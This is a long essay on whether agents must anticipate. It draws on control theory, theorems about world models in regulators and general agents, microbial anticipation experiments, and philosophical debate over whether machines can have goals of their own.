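Once control is perfect, there is no error left to respond to, but the oven is still on, so something inside the controller has to keep the cooler running. *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language account of an abstract version of the principle, lists this as an assumption: while everything is as it should be, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

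A different kind of disturbance needs a different model. If the oven's heating effect kept growing by 1.6 degrees per hour every hour, z would have to grow at the same rate. Since z grows at 16x, the kitchen would stay 0.1 degrees too warm. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, the controller needs a part that can oscillate with the same period:

dw<sub>1</sub>/dt = w<sub>2</sub>

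dw<sub>2</sub>/dt = −ω<sup>2</sup> w<sub>1</sub>

Here w<sub>1</sub> is the signal that matches the disturbance, w<sub>2</sub> is its rate of change, and ω sets how fast it oscillates. This is closer to anticipation, because the cooler can ease off in the late afternoon before any error occurs. But the oscillation stays in step with the disturbance, whereas a forecast would run ahead of it.

Every version of the principle needs an extra condition. Sontag notes that a system whose output is always zero "recovers" from every disturbance but contains no model. Francis and Wonham required the controller to keep working even if the thing it controls changes. Sontag instead requires the output to register sudden changes in the disturbance, and finds an integrator in a mathematical model of how *E. coli* adapts to a constant level of a chemical. According to *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological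 systems* (2010), the integrator may appear only after a system's equations are rewritten. The equations may therefore contain a model even if no one can identify a part of the cell that does the integrating.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, compared such models with beliefs that someone updates on new evidence. They found that one can always interpret such a model as a set of beliefs, but only a very simple set, to which evidence makes no real difference. The beliefs still change correctly over time, like those of a train passenger who follows the journey on the timetable and never looks out of the window.

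Engineers and neuroscientists often mean different things by "internal model". The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that a model of reality in our minds lets us predict events that haven't happened yet. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues open *Regulation without calibration* (2025) with this passage, then describe the gap between the two fields. They point out that integral control, which most industrial controllers use, requires no calibration. To handle a more complicated disturbance, a controller would need an exact copy of the process that generates it, which they consider unrealistic when surroundings vary.

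The principle is also about perfect control, which organisms seldom need. With K = 99 and no integral action, the controller had no internal model of the oven and still kept the kitchen within 0.1 degrees of the right temperature. An animal that can tolerate small errors could also manage without an internal model.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that every successful regulator has a model, but they changed what having a model means. By their definition, a system has a model if an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

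A simple thermostat illustrates how this works. When its heater is on, the room gets 1 degree warmer at each step, and when the heater is off, the room gets 1 degree cooler. The thermostat turns the heater on if it senses 19 degrees or less, turns it off at 21 degrees or more, and otherwise leaves it alone. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, it goes round a cycle of four combinations:

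| Heater | Room now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | Room warms to 20, heater stays on |
| On | 20 | Room warms to 21, heater goes off |
| Off | 21 | Room cools to 20, heater stays off |
| Off | 20 | Room cools to 19, heater comes on |

Call this set of combinations R. All of them satisfy the goal, and the system never leaves them. Virgo and colleagues then define the beliefs as follows:

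ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Here x is the state of the regulator, y is a state of the environment, and ψ(x) is the set of environmental states that the regulator "believes" to be possible. An observer can describe the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 degrees with the heater on would expect 20 or 21 next, and after reading 21 would conclude that it was 21. At that reading the thermostat turns the heater off, so its belief becomes "20 or 21", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget details it doesn't need. They prove that there is a starting point from which a regulator can stay within its goal indefinitely if and only if an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it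 that imply its goal is always met.

The proof covers systems that regulate themselves as well as systems that regulate their surroundings, so an animal that keeps its body temperature steady has a model of its environment in this sense. A doorstop also has such a model, but because the doorstop has only one state, its "belief" never changes and amounts to the assumption that everything will stay within the range where it works. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designing a regulator must start with building a model.

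The observer chooses the system's boundary and goal, as in Abel and colleagues' account, and the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, as in Dennett's. But the thermostat itself stores only whether the heater is on. The observer's description includes how the room will change next, so the observer makes the prediction. The theorem also assumes that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to cases where something does.

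### What a versatile agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to pursue many different long-term goals must contain a model of its world. For such agents, the result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by responding to it directly.

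They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the full state and has at least two actions. The probabilities of what follows each action don't change over time. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance must be at least 90% of the best possible.

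Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who knows only how the agent would act can work out an estimate P̂ with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

They obtain the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot throws balls at a bin from a fixed spot, and 75% of them go in. An experimenter gives it the goal of having either at most r or more than r of its next 100 throws go in, and arranges the task so that its actions reveal which it is pursuing. The robot has to make the same throw each time, so it can't miss on purpose. When r is 60, a good agent will go for "more than 60", and when r is 90, it will go for "at most 90". A perfect agent switches when r reaches 75. The experimenter can therefore use the switching point to estimate the probability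 as about 0.75 without watching any throws.

An agent that makes mistakes may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the limit on the error depends on δ. For P = 0.75, the formula gives these limits:

| Longest sequence of subgoals (n) | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as possible must therefore contain accurate information about its environment if it can perform that well on long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

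Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, by contrast, can act perfectly without having learned anything that would narrow down the probabilities of those outcomes, as Richens and colleagues prove. Suppose one switch usually lights a lamp and another usually leaves it dark. An agent that cares only about the next moment will press the first switch when it wants light and the second when it wants darkness, whether the switches light the lamp 90% and 10% of the time or 60% and 40%. Its behaviour shows which switch is better but not by how much.

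*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The agent can also be less general than the earlier result required, since the proof needs only goals that offer two alternatives.

None of these theorems apply to a thermostat, or probably to a bacterium, because nobody can give either one a new goal made up of a hundred steps. Something can change its situation to suit itself without being that versatile. The theorems are more relevant to people and to machines that can carry out many different instructions.

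### Powers and the control of perception

The psychologist William Powers gave the best-developed case against making prediction central to purpose. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) mainly argues that control systems control what they sense and not what they do. An organism compares what it senses with an internal reference signal, which specifies what it should be sensing, and acts to reduce the difference. For Powers, a purpose is just such a reference signal.

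In the kitchen with K = 9, doubling the oven's effect from 10 to 20 doubles the cooling from 9 to 18 degrees per hour, while the temperature rises by only 1 degree. The cooler has no information about the oven, and its output changes because the temperature would otherwise change much more, but someone who watched only the cooler would think it was reacting to the oven. Powers thought psychologists had made this mistake about animals by treating behaviour as a response to a stimulus. Powers also blamed a diagram by Wiener in which "input" meant the reference signal, because generations of readers took it to mean what the system senses.

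This view is appealing in large part because disturbances are often impossible to predict. In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers from 1989, Richard Marken observes that animals repeatedly weave webs, build dams and migrate to the same places, although conditions are never quite the same. They succeed by varying what they do. A cyclist in a gusty wind needs only to notice the bicycle starting to lean, not to know when the next gust will come. Powers explains more complicated behaviour by a hierarchy of control systems, in which higher systems control more complex perceptions.

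This works well when actions take effect quickly. Powers's mathematical analysis assumes that the system settles fast enough to ignore delays. It works less well with long delays, which is why the controller for underfloor heating needed a forecast. If the cooling took three hours to reach the kitchen, a controller that waited for an error couldn't affect the kitchen until it was 9.5 degrees too warm. Responding more strongly can make things worse. With K = 9 and no integral action, any delay longer than about 11 minutes makes the temperature swing further and further in both directions.

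Powers could reply that people cope with delays by controlling other perceptions. Someone who takes a coat at noon because the evening will be cold is making sure they can see or feel the coat on their arm, and will go back for it if they can't. This seems a fair description of how they carry out the action. But they want the coat on their arm only because they expect a cold evening, so the prediction still happens, not in the control system but in whatever sets its reference signal.

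### Is containing a model a way of anticipating?

The number z in the kitchen is the hardest case to classify. While the oven stays on, z matches both the oven's present effect and its effect an hour from now. Because the two effects are the same, a constant disturbance can't show whether z stands for the present or the future. The match therefore doesn't establish that z is an internal prediction that nothing will change, or that it meets Rosen's requirement that a model's present state stand for a later state. When someone turns off the oven, z matches neither the present effect nor the future one, because it still reflects past errors. At most, the controller has anticipation built into its design, since the engineer chose integral action because disturbances like the oven usually last for a while.

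The daily oscillator is a better candidate for an internal prediction, because its present state determines how the signal will continue. But the controller's action at five o'clock depends only on the oscillator's value at five o'clock. To use the oscillator as a forecast, the controller would have to work out its value at some later time and act on that value now, as the heating controller with a model of the house did. A controller that had to cancel the daily disturbance would need to do something like this if the cooling took an hour to arrive.

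For the versatile agents of Richens and colleagues, the information is certainly about what will happen, because it consists of the probabilities of what follows each action. But they say they have proved only that the agent's pattern of behaviour encodes this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. An experimenter could use either-or goals to extract the probabilities from the table, but looking up an entry involves no forecast, so the table would have only built-in anticipation.

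This possibility is remote for any real agent in a complicated environment because, as Adlam and colleagues point out, the stored list would be impossibly long. A system that has to produce the same behaviour with limited memory probably works out at least some consequences as it goes along. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside it, as researchers have begun to do with language models. For organisms with a few simple goals, there isn't even a theorem suggesting that they must contain information about consequences.

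## Do bacteria and slime moulds anticipate?

Experiments can test whether the simplest organisms anticipate. If they do, a theorist can require every agent to anticipate without excluding these organisms. Since 2008, biologists have reported anticipation in bacteria, yeast, a slime mould and an amoeba. It matters a lot whether the biologists found built-in anticipation or internal predictions.

### How *E. coli* steers

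*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several long filaments. When the filaments all turn one way, they form a bundle and the cell runs roughly straight for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. It can't choose where to go next, only how long to keep going the way it is going. It does this as follows:

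1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind chemicals such as aspartate, an amino acid. A receptor with nothing bound to it tends to activate an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. This form of CheY makes the motors reverse, so the cell tumbles.
2. When more aspartate binds, the receptors become less active, and the cell tumbles less often.
3. Another enzyme gradually attaches methyl groups (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to the receptors, which makes them more active again. A third enzyme removes methyl groups from receptors that are too active. After a while the receptors are back to their usual activity, even though the extra aspartate is still bound to them.
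4. The binding therefore reflects the concentration now, while the methyl groups reflect what it was a few seconds ago. How often the cell tumbles depends on the difference.

In effect, the cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. Like the number *z* in the kitchen's integral controller, the methyl groups change until the error is gone.

Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that such bacteria compare concentrations at different times, not at different places. They suddenly moved *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one evenly mixed solution to another with more of an attractive chemical. No direction in the new solution was better than any other, but the bacteria still swam smoothly for a while before they went back to tumbling.

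### Is measuring a trend a prediction?

A trend can tell a cell something about the future. Suppose a cell is swimming up a steady gradient. If it doesn't tumble, it will go on climbing, but collisions with water molecules turn it by about 30 degrees in one second and 90 degrees in ten. On average, its rate of climb after *t* seconds is:

expected rate = present rate × e<sup>−t/8</sup>

The cell's expected rate falls to 88% of its present value after one second and to only 29% after ten. This helps explain why the cell compares such short periods, since older measurements would be of little use in working out its current direction.

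Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde calculated in 2015 how accurately cell signalling can predict a changing signal. Only the signal's present level helps if each change is independent of the one before, but its rate of change also helps if changes tend to continue. Their simulations suggest that *E. coli* can reliably predict changes in concentration in this way.

"Predict" here means that the cell's state carries information about a later concentration. A barometer's reading carries information about a later storm too, so this doesn't settle whether the cell's state stands for the later concentration. Macnab and Koshland's bacteria would have swum the same way whether they were predicting an improvement that never came or reacting to one that had just happened, so their behaviour doesn't settle it either.

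The simpler description is that evolution built anticipation into the cell as a rule, "keep going while things are getting better", which works because the next second usually resembles the last one. The same description fits some slower responses to a trend. *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, reports that a drop in nutrients is enough to make the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* start gathering into mounds called fruiting bodies, and that the process stops if nutrients rise again. Biologists had long thought this gathering was a response to starvation. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* found that, for yeast, a low or falling level of a preferred nutrient can similarly serve as a cue that the nutrient will run out.

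### Preparing for the gut

One kind of event can also be a sign that another is coming. *E. coli* warms to 37°C as soon as it enters a mammal's mouth, but it runs short of oxygen only later, in the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, reasoned that a cell would benefit from treating the warmth as a sign that oxygen was about to fall, because it could shut down the machinery that uses oxygen before the oxygen was gone.

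They grew *E. coli* in vessels that let them control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. When they raised the temperature from 25 to 37°C with plenty of oxygen, the cells turned down genes for using oxygen and turned up genes that suit low oxygen. The table shows how closely the response to a fall in oxygen matched the responses to other changes (1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect opposite).

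| Change | Correlation with the response to a fall in oxygen |
|---|---|
| Rise in temperature | 0.39 |
| Stress from dissolved salts or sugars | 0.11 |
| Ultraviolet light | −0.06 |
| Rise in oxygen | −0.50 |

The low figures for ultraviolet light and dissolved substances make it unlikely that the cells were just showing a general response to stress. But some fixed feature of the cell's chemistry might still have tied the two responses together. To test this, Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed the usual pattern and raised bacteria in conditions where oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in warm, oxygen-rich conditions sped up by more than 50%. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation was 0.19 in the evolved bacteria and 0.53 in their ancestors, which shows that evolution could weaken the link.

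One result fits the hypothesis less well. A fall in oxygen also turned on the genes that protect against heat, even though bacteria entering the gut meet the heat first. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cell uses each change to confirm where it is now. That is plausible, but it could also explain the main result without anticipation. Both changes indicate that the cell is inside an animal, so both may trigger much the same genes.

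A response that works in only one direction is better evidence of anticipation, and Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) reported two in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*. In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose about three hours before it meets another sugar, maltose. Lactose modestly turns on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose doesn't prepare the cell for lactose. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* explains that this lets the bacteria skip the delay that usually comes with a change of sugar. It adds that bacteria raised in constant lactose lost both the early response and its advantage, which suggests that the response is a disadvantage when no maltose follows. In wine yeast, stresses typical of early fermentation gave resistance to later ones, but the later stresses didn't protect the yeast against the earlier ones.

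Follow-up work has been less clear. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, studied seven food sources, six of them sugars, whose levels vary along the gut. They predicted which genes each food should turn on if *E. coli* anticipated the next one, and 67% of these predictions were correct. This result is hard to judge because they compared it with a random pattern in only three cases. For some foods, they also had no measured concentrations and estimated them from the amounts or activity of enzymes. Tagkopoulos took part in both studies, so this isn't an independent replication.

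The most informative result was that galactose turned off the maltose genes in *E. coli*. The gut has more galactose near its start and more maltose near its end, so the anticipation hypothesis predicts that galactose should turn those genes on. Rai and colleagues produced mutants in which it did, and these did 12 to 20% worse than normal bacteria, even when maltose arrived an hour after the galactose. This is a good explanation of why *E. coli* doesn't prepare for maltose in this case. But the hypothesis could easily become impossible to refute if every match counted as anticipation and every mismatch as a case where anticipation would have done too much harm. Measuring the harm, as they did, is the best protection against that.

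*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a broader search in a different bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, covering 203 pairs of growth conditions. If the bacterium used one condition to anticipate another, the first should turn on genes needed only in the second. Only two pairs showed this clearly. In the stronger one, amino acids turned on genes for living on gelatin, probably because the bacterium can't distinguish amino acids from the short chains of them found in gelatin. This is only weak evidence against the gut results, because there was no particular reason to expect most of these conditions to follow one another in nature. But it suggests that such links are not common by default.

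Even the best of these cases show only built-in anticipation, because the cell responds to warmth or lactose that is there now.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues also evolved simulated networks, one of which went further by keeping an internal sign of coming food after the signal for it had ended. In the simulation, food arrived some time after either of two signals, but not when both came together. While the first signal lasted, the network built up a protein and blocked it from changing into the form that harvests food. When the signal ended, the block wore off, and the protein changed form just as the food arrived. This is close to an internal prediction, but experimenters would still have to find such a network working in a real cell.

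### Bacteria that prepare for winter

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that live by photosynthesis, so they depend on daylight. In *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024) kept one species, *Synechococcus elongatus*, at a constant 30°C for eight days, giving some cells 8 hours of light a day, some 12 and some 16. They then put all the cells on ice. Those given short, winter-like days survived two to three times better than the others, although they had never been cold.

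Short days also bring less light overall, which might have explained this result, so Jabbur and colleagues repeated the experiment at three brightnesses. Cells from short days survived better at every brightness. Cells without the three daily-clock genes survived no better after short days, although they did survive better after dimmer light. In normal cells, short days also changed the membrane fats about as much as a day at 20°C did, and this change keeps membranes fluid in the cold.

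One short day had no effect, and the full response took at least four, during which the cells went through about 3.2 generations. The response therefore depends on some record that cells pass to their descendants. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* (2025) points out that biologists have studied this response in only one bacterial species and don't yet know how it works. A simple hourglass-like timer that started at dawn or dusk might be enough in principle.

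The preparation for winter is the same kind of thing as a tree's dropping its leaves. The anticipation is built in, along with a memory of how many short days there have been. The daily clock is a better candidate for an internal prediction. It keeps a cycle of about 24 hours without any outside cue, according to the review *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock* (2026). Late at night, a cell can start preparing its photosynthetic machinery before there is any light to react to. If someone kept the cell in the dark the next morning, the clock would still reach its dawn state, and that state would be wrong. Evolution fixed the length of the cycle, but the cell itself has a state that changes ahead of sunrise and affects what it does.

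### The pulse that never came

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as a single giant cell with many nuclei, crawling about a centimetre an hour. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along narrow lanes in warm, damp air. Three times, usually at intervals of an hour, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and each time the slime mould slowed down. They then left the air warm and damp, but many of the slime moulds slowed down again an hour after the last cool, dry spell.

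With pulses an hour apart, 60% of the slime moulds slowed down on time at least once, and 10% did so three times. When Saigusa and colleagues used other intervals, from 30 to 90 minutes, the timing of the slowdown changed to match. This matters because the control group had no regular series of pulses beforehand, so comparison with it alone couldn't rule out that any three pulses cause a slowdown about an hour later.

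Saigusa and colleagues explain the slowdown with a simple model. The slime mould contains many chemical processes that rise and fall at different speeds, and each of them follows this equation:

dθ/dt = ω + k H(t) sin(2πθ) + noise

Here θ is how far the process is through its cycle, from 0 to 1, and ω is its natural frequency. H is 1 during a pulse and 0 otherwise, and k is the strength of the pulse. Each process slows the slime mould most when θ is 0.5. During a pulse, the sine term pushes θ towards 0.5 from either side.

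A process with a 60-minute cycle is back at 0.5 when the next pulse arrives, so each pulse brings more of these processes into step. A process with a 45-minute cycle has reached 0.83 by then, and the pulse interrupts it. When the pulses stop, the 60-minute processes still pass through 0.5 together an hour later, and the slime mould slows down. Processes with slightly different cycles then drift apart, and the slowdowns disappear. But those with the same cycle stay in step, so one more pulse can line up the groups again. Real slime moulds did slow down again an hour after a single new pulse, but only when the original interval had been an hour, so Saigusa and colleagues are not sure this counts as recall.

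The model makes the behaviour less mysterious, but it also makes the slime mould look like a playground swing. A swing pushed every three seconds will come back three seconds after the last push, without expecting another. The slime mould differs in that its rhythm controls how it moves, and it moves more slowly in conditions that can harm it. But the experiment didn't test whether slowing down in advance helps it. Dry air can badly hurt very small slime moulds, so one could expose them to regular and irregular pulses of it and see which group survives better.

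This still seems to be a very simple internal prediction. The state of the rhythms corresponds to the time of a later pulse and affects what the slime mould does when that time comes. Unlike the cyanobacterium's clock, the slime mould's timing comes from the individual's own experience. Saigusa and colleagues note that cycles of half an hour to an hour and a half are uncommon in nature, so evolution is unlikely to have prepared the slime mould for these intervals.

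Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, ran a similar experiment on another single-celled organism. They shone blue light on 21 amoebae four times, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between flashes. The light slows the flow of fluid inside an amoeba. When a fifth flash was due but didn't come, the typical speed of the flow fell by 30%, from 23 to 16 thousandths of a millimetre per second, and then recovered.

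Mueller and colleagues counted a cell as anticipating if its lowest speed was more than 20% below its typical speed just before. Their figures for individual cells show how often this happened at different times:

| Time | Cells that slowed by more than 20%, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Before any flashes, first check | 5 |
| Before any flashes, second check | 8 |
| First missing flash | 19 |
| Second missing flash | 8 |
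| Third missing flash | 11 |

The first missing flash clearly had an effect. At the other two, the amoebae's behaviour was not much different from before they had been exposed to any light, so the claim that nearly a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes is much weaker. The people measuring the speeds also knew which part of the experiment they were looking at, and no group had flashes at irregular intervals. The study extends the finding to a new species, but someone should repeat it with blinded measurement and a group given irregular flashes.

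### Who does the anticipating?

No cell in these experiments compared the results of different actions, so none came close to planning. For the bacteria that prepare for the gut, it isn't even clear that the cell itself anticipates. The biologist Yitzhak Pilpel, who worked on the sugar and yeast experiments, compares the microorganisms with Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell. In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*, he says that in microorganisms evolution takes the place of conditioning, "but the end result is similar."

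The end result is similar only while the environment stays the same. If food stops following the bell, the dog eventually stops salivating. When low oxygen stopped following warmth, no *E. coli* cell is known to have changed its response to warmth. Instead, cells with mutations that weakened the response grew faster and replaced the rest. Tagkopoulos and colleagues call this associative learning, but if anything learned, it was the population.

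Strictly speaking, nothing anticipates in built-in anticipation, since neither the cell nor natural selection makes forecasts. Selection preserved cells whose responses had worked in the past, and those responses keep working as long as the future is like the past.

This means that a theorist who requires agents to anticipate can't simply cite these bacteria as meeting that requirement, but it doesn't show that the cell isn't acting. Fulda treats whether an organism has goals of its own as a separate question from how selection shaped its parts, and that seems right. People like sweet food because of how their ancestors lived, but when someone reaches for a biscuit, the action is still their own.

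At the rate the cyanobacteria divided in short days, they would go through about 24 generations in a month, and the cold usually arrives one to two months after the days begin to shorten. A cell that starts to prepare in autumn will therefore no longer exist as a single cell by winter. Jabbur and colleagues say that the advantage makes sense if selection acts on the lineage. But bacteria reproduce by dividing, so no parent dies and leaves the benefit to its young, and it is hard to say whether the cell prepares for its own future or its descendants'.

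An association learned within one lifetime would avoid these difficulties. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* explains that such learning requires a mechanism in the learner that records how two features of the world vary together. The expectation would then belong to the individual, could cover events its ancestors never met, and could be lost when it proved wrong. For Dretske, who made learning the mark of an agent, this kind of learning would distinguish the bird from the plant.

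One could test whether *E. coli* learns associations by repeatedly warming two genetically identical groups of cells, following each warming with less oxygen for one group and more for the other. If the groups then responded differently to warmth alone, before mutation and selection had time to change them, the cells would have learned. Slime moulds pass a simpler version of this test, since those exposed to pulses at different intervals slow down at different times, but they learn the rhythm of one event rather than a link between two. Their expectation also seems to fade because the rhythms drift out of step, not because anything in them detects a missing pulse. Mueller and colleagues mention recent experiments suggesting that some single cells can learn associations, but warn that such results are hard to replicate because they vary so much between species.

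So the stricter condition excludes fewer simple organisms than it may seem to, but this may not help those who defend it. If agency requires anticipation, the anticipation presumably has to guide the behaviour in question. A cell's internal clock might anticipate sunrise, but that wouldn't make its swimming an action if the cell swam by reacting to what it had sensed in the last few seconds. On present evidence, no internal prediction guides the swimming of *E. coli*, the standard example of simple agency.

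### Does a bacterium deliberate?

The philosopher Hugh Desmond agrees that a response which evolution set up in advance isn't agency, but he thinks it lacks deliberation, not prediction. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023), he argues that natural selection "pre-decides" what an organism will do in familiar types of situations. In his view, the organism acts for itself only when its inherited goals conflict and don't settle what to do.

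Desmond's main example is a gazelle that is grazing when a lion appears. It can't both feed and flee, and neither goal always matters more. The gazelle stops, perhaps moves a little to get a better look, and then runs or goes back to grazing. Desmond compares this to what physicists call symmetry breaking, in which a system with several equally likely outcomes ends up with one of them. A rock balanced on a cliff edge also does this when it falls to one side, but Desmond argues that the wind tips the rock, whereas the gazelle weighs what it sees and decides for itself.

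*E. coli* can receive conflicting chemical signals. One type of receptor responds to aspartate, which attracts the bacterium. Another responds both to serine, which attracts it, and to leucine, which repels it. The receptors sit in clusters, where the state of one can affect the output of the whole cluster. Desmond says the bacterium may pause when the signals conflict. How strongly a chemical attracts bacteria is a poor guide to how much it helps them grow, so selection hasn't simply made them swim towards the best food. If the exact mix of receptors in a cluster is unique to one cell and not inherited, that would be a reason to credit the cell with the decision. Desmond doesn't settle whether the cell decides, but sets out what evidence would help to settle it.

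That evidence probably wouldn't be enough. Desmond says that a judge who applies fixed weights to a list of factors is calculating, not deliberating, because whoever chose the weights made the decision. A cluster of receptors that combines its signals and changes the rate of tumbling looks like the same kind of calculation. If the weights differ from cell to cell because some cells happened to get more receptors of some type, then the weights were set by chance rather than by the cell, and Desmond says that a random choice isn't deliberation either.

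We also risk mistaking our own ignorance for an organism's agency. Desmond thinks that peahens probably deliberate over mates, partly because no known feature of a peacock guarantees that a peahen will accept him. Desmond admits that someone may yet find such a feature. Similarly, an unexplained turn by a bacterium may only mean that nobody has measured the right receptor.

The account also seems to exclude too much. A gazelle that bolts as soon as it sees a lion charging has no conflict to resolve, but its running is as clearly an action as hesitating would be. By this standard, a bacterium that swims towards the only food around would not be acting either, though it would be if something repellent lay in the way.

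Even if Desmond's account is right, it doesn't support the view that agents must anticipate. Deliberation in his sense doesn't require representing a result, so it isn't planning. The gazelle may well picture what the lion will do next, but the bacterium would only have to settle a conflict between signals it is receiving now.

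## Does an agent need goals of its own?

A navigation app forecasts more than any bacterium does. It plans by predicting how long several routes will take and picking the quickest. Yet many people would deny that it is an agent, because the driver chose the destination and a company decided that routes should be quick. On this view, the app's goals are borrowed from its designer or user, whereas a bacterium's goals are its own because they arise from the bacterium itself.

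The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if it arises from the system itself.
3. Designers, trainers or users set the goals of every machine.
4. So no machine has goals of its own.
5. So no machine is an agent.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps. Some philosophers reject step 1. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) proposes asking only whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. That test doesn't mention where the system's goals came from. But such a test has trouble with cases like the toy boat, which somebody else steers, so it is worth finding out whether step 2 can be defended.

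The phrase "arises from the system itself" runs together three questions. One is where the goal came from, another is whether the system can revise it, and the last is whether anything is at stake for the system if it fails. The answers don't always go together:

| System and goal | Did the goal start with the system? | Can the system revise it? | Is anything at stake for the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
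| Thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees | No, somebody set the dial | No | No |
| Bacterium that swims towards sugar | Partly, since it needs the sugar itself but inherited the behaviour | No | Yes, it may starve |
| Adult who keeps promises because their parents taught them to | No | Yes | Yes |
| Imaginary program that can replace the goals its programmers gave it | No | Yes | Not obviously |

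### Working for somebody else

The simplest reason for calling a machine's goals borrowed is that machines exist to serve people's ends. Nicholson (2013) argues that organisms differ from machines most significantly in being intrinsically rather than extrinsically purposive. In a later paper, Nicholson explains that a machine serves the interests of its maker or user, not its own. For example, a sewing machine that drops stitches is a nuisance to the person sewing but loses nothing itself.

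The contrast between organisms and machines has a long history. *From technique to normativity* quotes the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who wrote in 1952 that organisms build, regulate and repair themselves, while a machine needs a mechanic to build it and someone to watch over it. Kant had already described how organisms help themselves after an injury. Nahas, who wants to move beyond the contrast, traces its influence through the twentieth century.

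Serving someone else's ends is not enough to rule out agency. A guide dog learns its job from a trainer and does it for its owner, but it is clearly acting when it stops at a kerb. Nicholson could reply that the dog also has interests of its own, such as food and rest. That is a good reply, but the argument then depends on whether a machine has any interests rather than on whom it works for.

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues and add that an agent must anticipate outcomes as it chooses among options. They conclude that when a machine seems to act, it only reflects the agency of the people who made it. They ask who would judge whether an AI system's action had succeeded, the system or its creator. Nobody has to judge this for a hungry animal, because it stays hungry if it finds no food. They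 also stress that life is precarious, since organisms have to find food and avoid being eaten, whereas an AI system can't maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware.

A program that tests its own work before handing it over judges its own success in one sense. Soto and Sonnenschein could answer that somebody gave it the test, but that objection is about where the standard came from, whereas their point about precariousness is about what the system stands to lose.

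Machines can also form sub-goals that nobody gave them. A delivery robot with a low battery may recharge before it sets off. Critics can object that this sub-goal means nothing apart from a human aim, because recharging is useful only for delivering the parcel, and the delivery matters only because a customer wants the parcel. This seems right about what makes recharging worthwhile. But people's sub-goals depend on their final goals too, since hardly anyone wants to stand at a bus stop for its own sake. And if the customer cancels the order but the message doesn't reach the robot, it will still recharge and set off. Predicting its route would still require knowing what it needed for the delivery, even though no human aim remained. So the objection shows at most that a machine's sub-goals have the same origin as its main goal.

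### Having something to lose

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases the argument on the self-maintenance theory, in which an organism's most basic goal is to go on existing. An algorithm doesn't have to maintain itself, so it has no such goal, and in Jaeger's view it acts on somebody's behalf or not at all. Jaeger applies this to language models too. Their training on huge collections of text makes their set task harder to see, but people still chose that task, which is to complete phrases.

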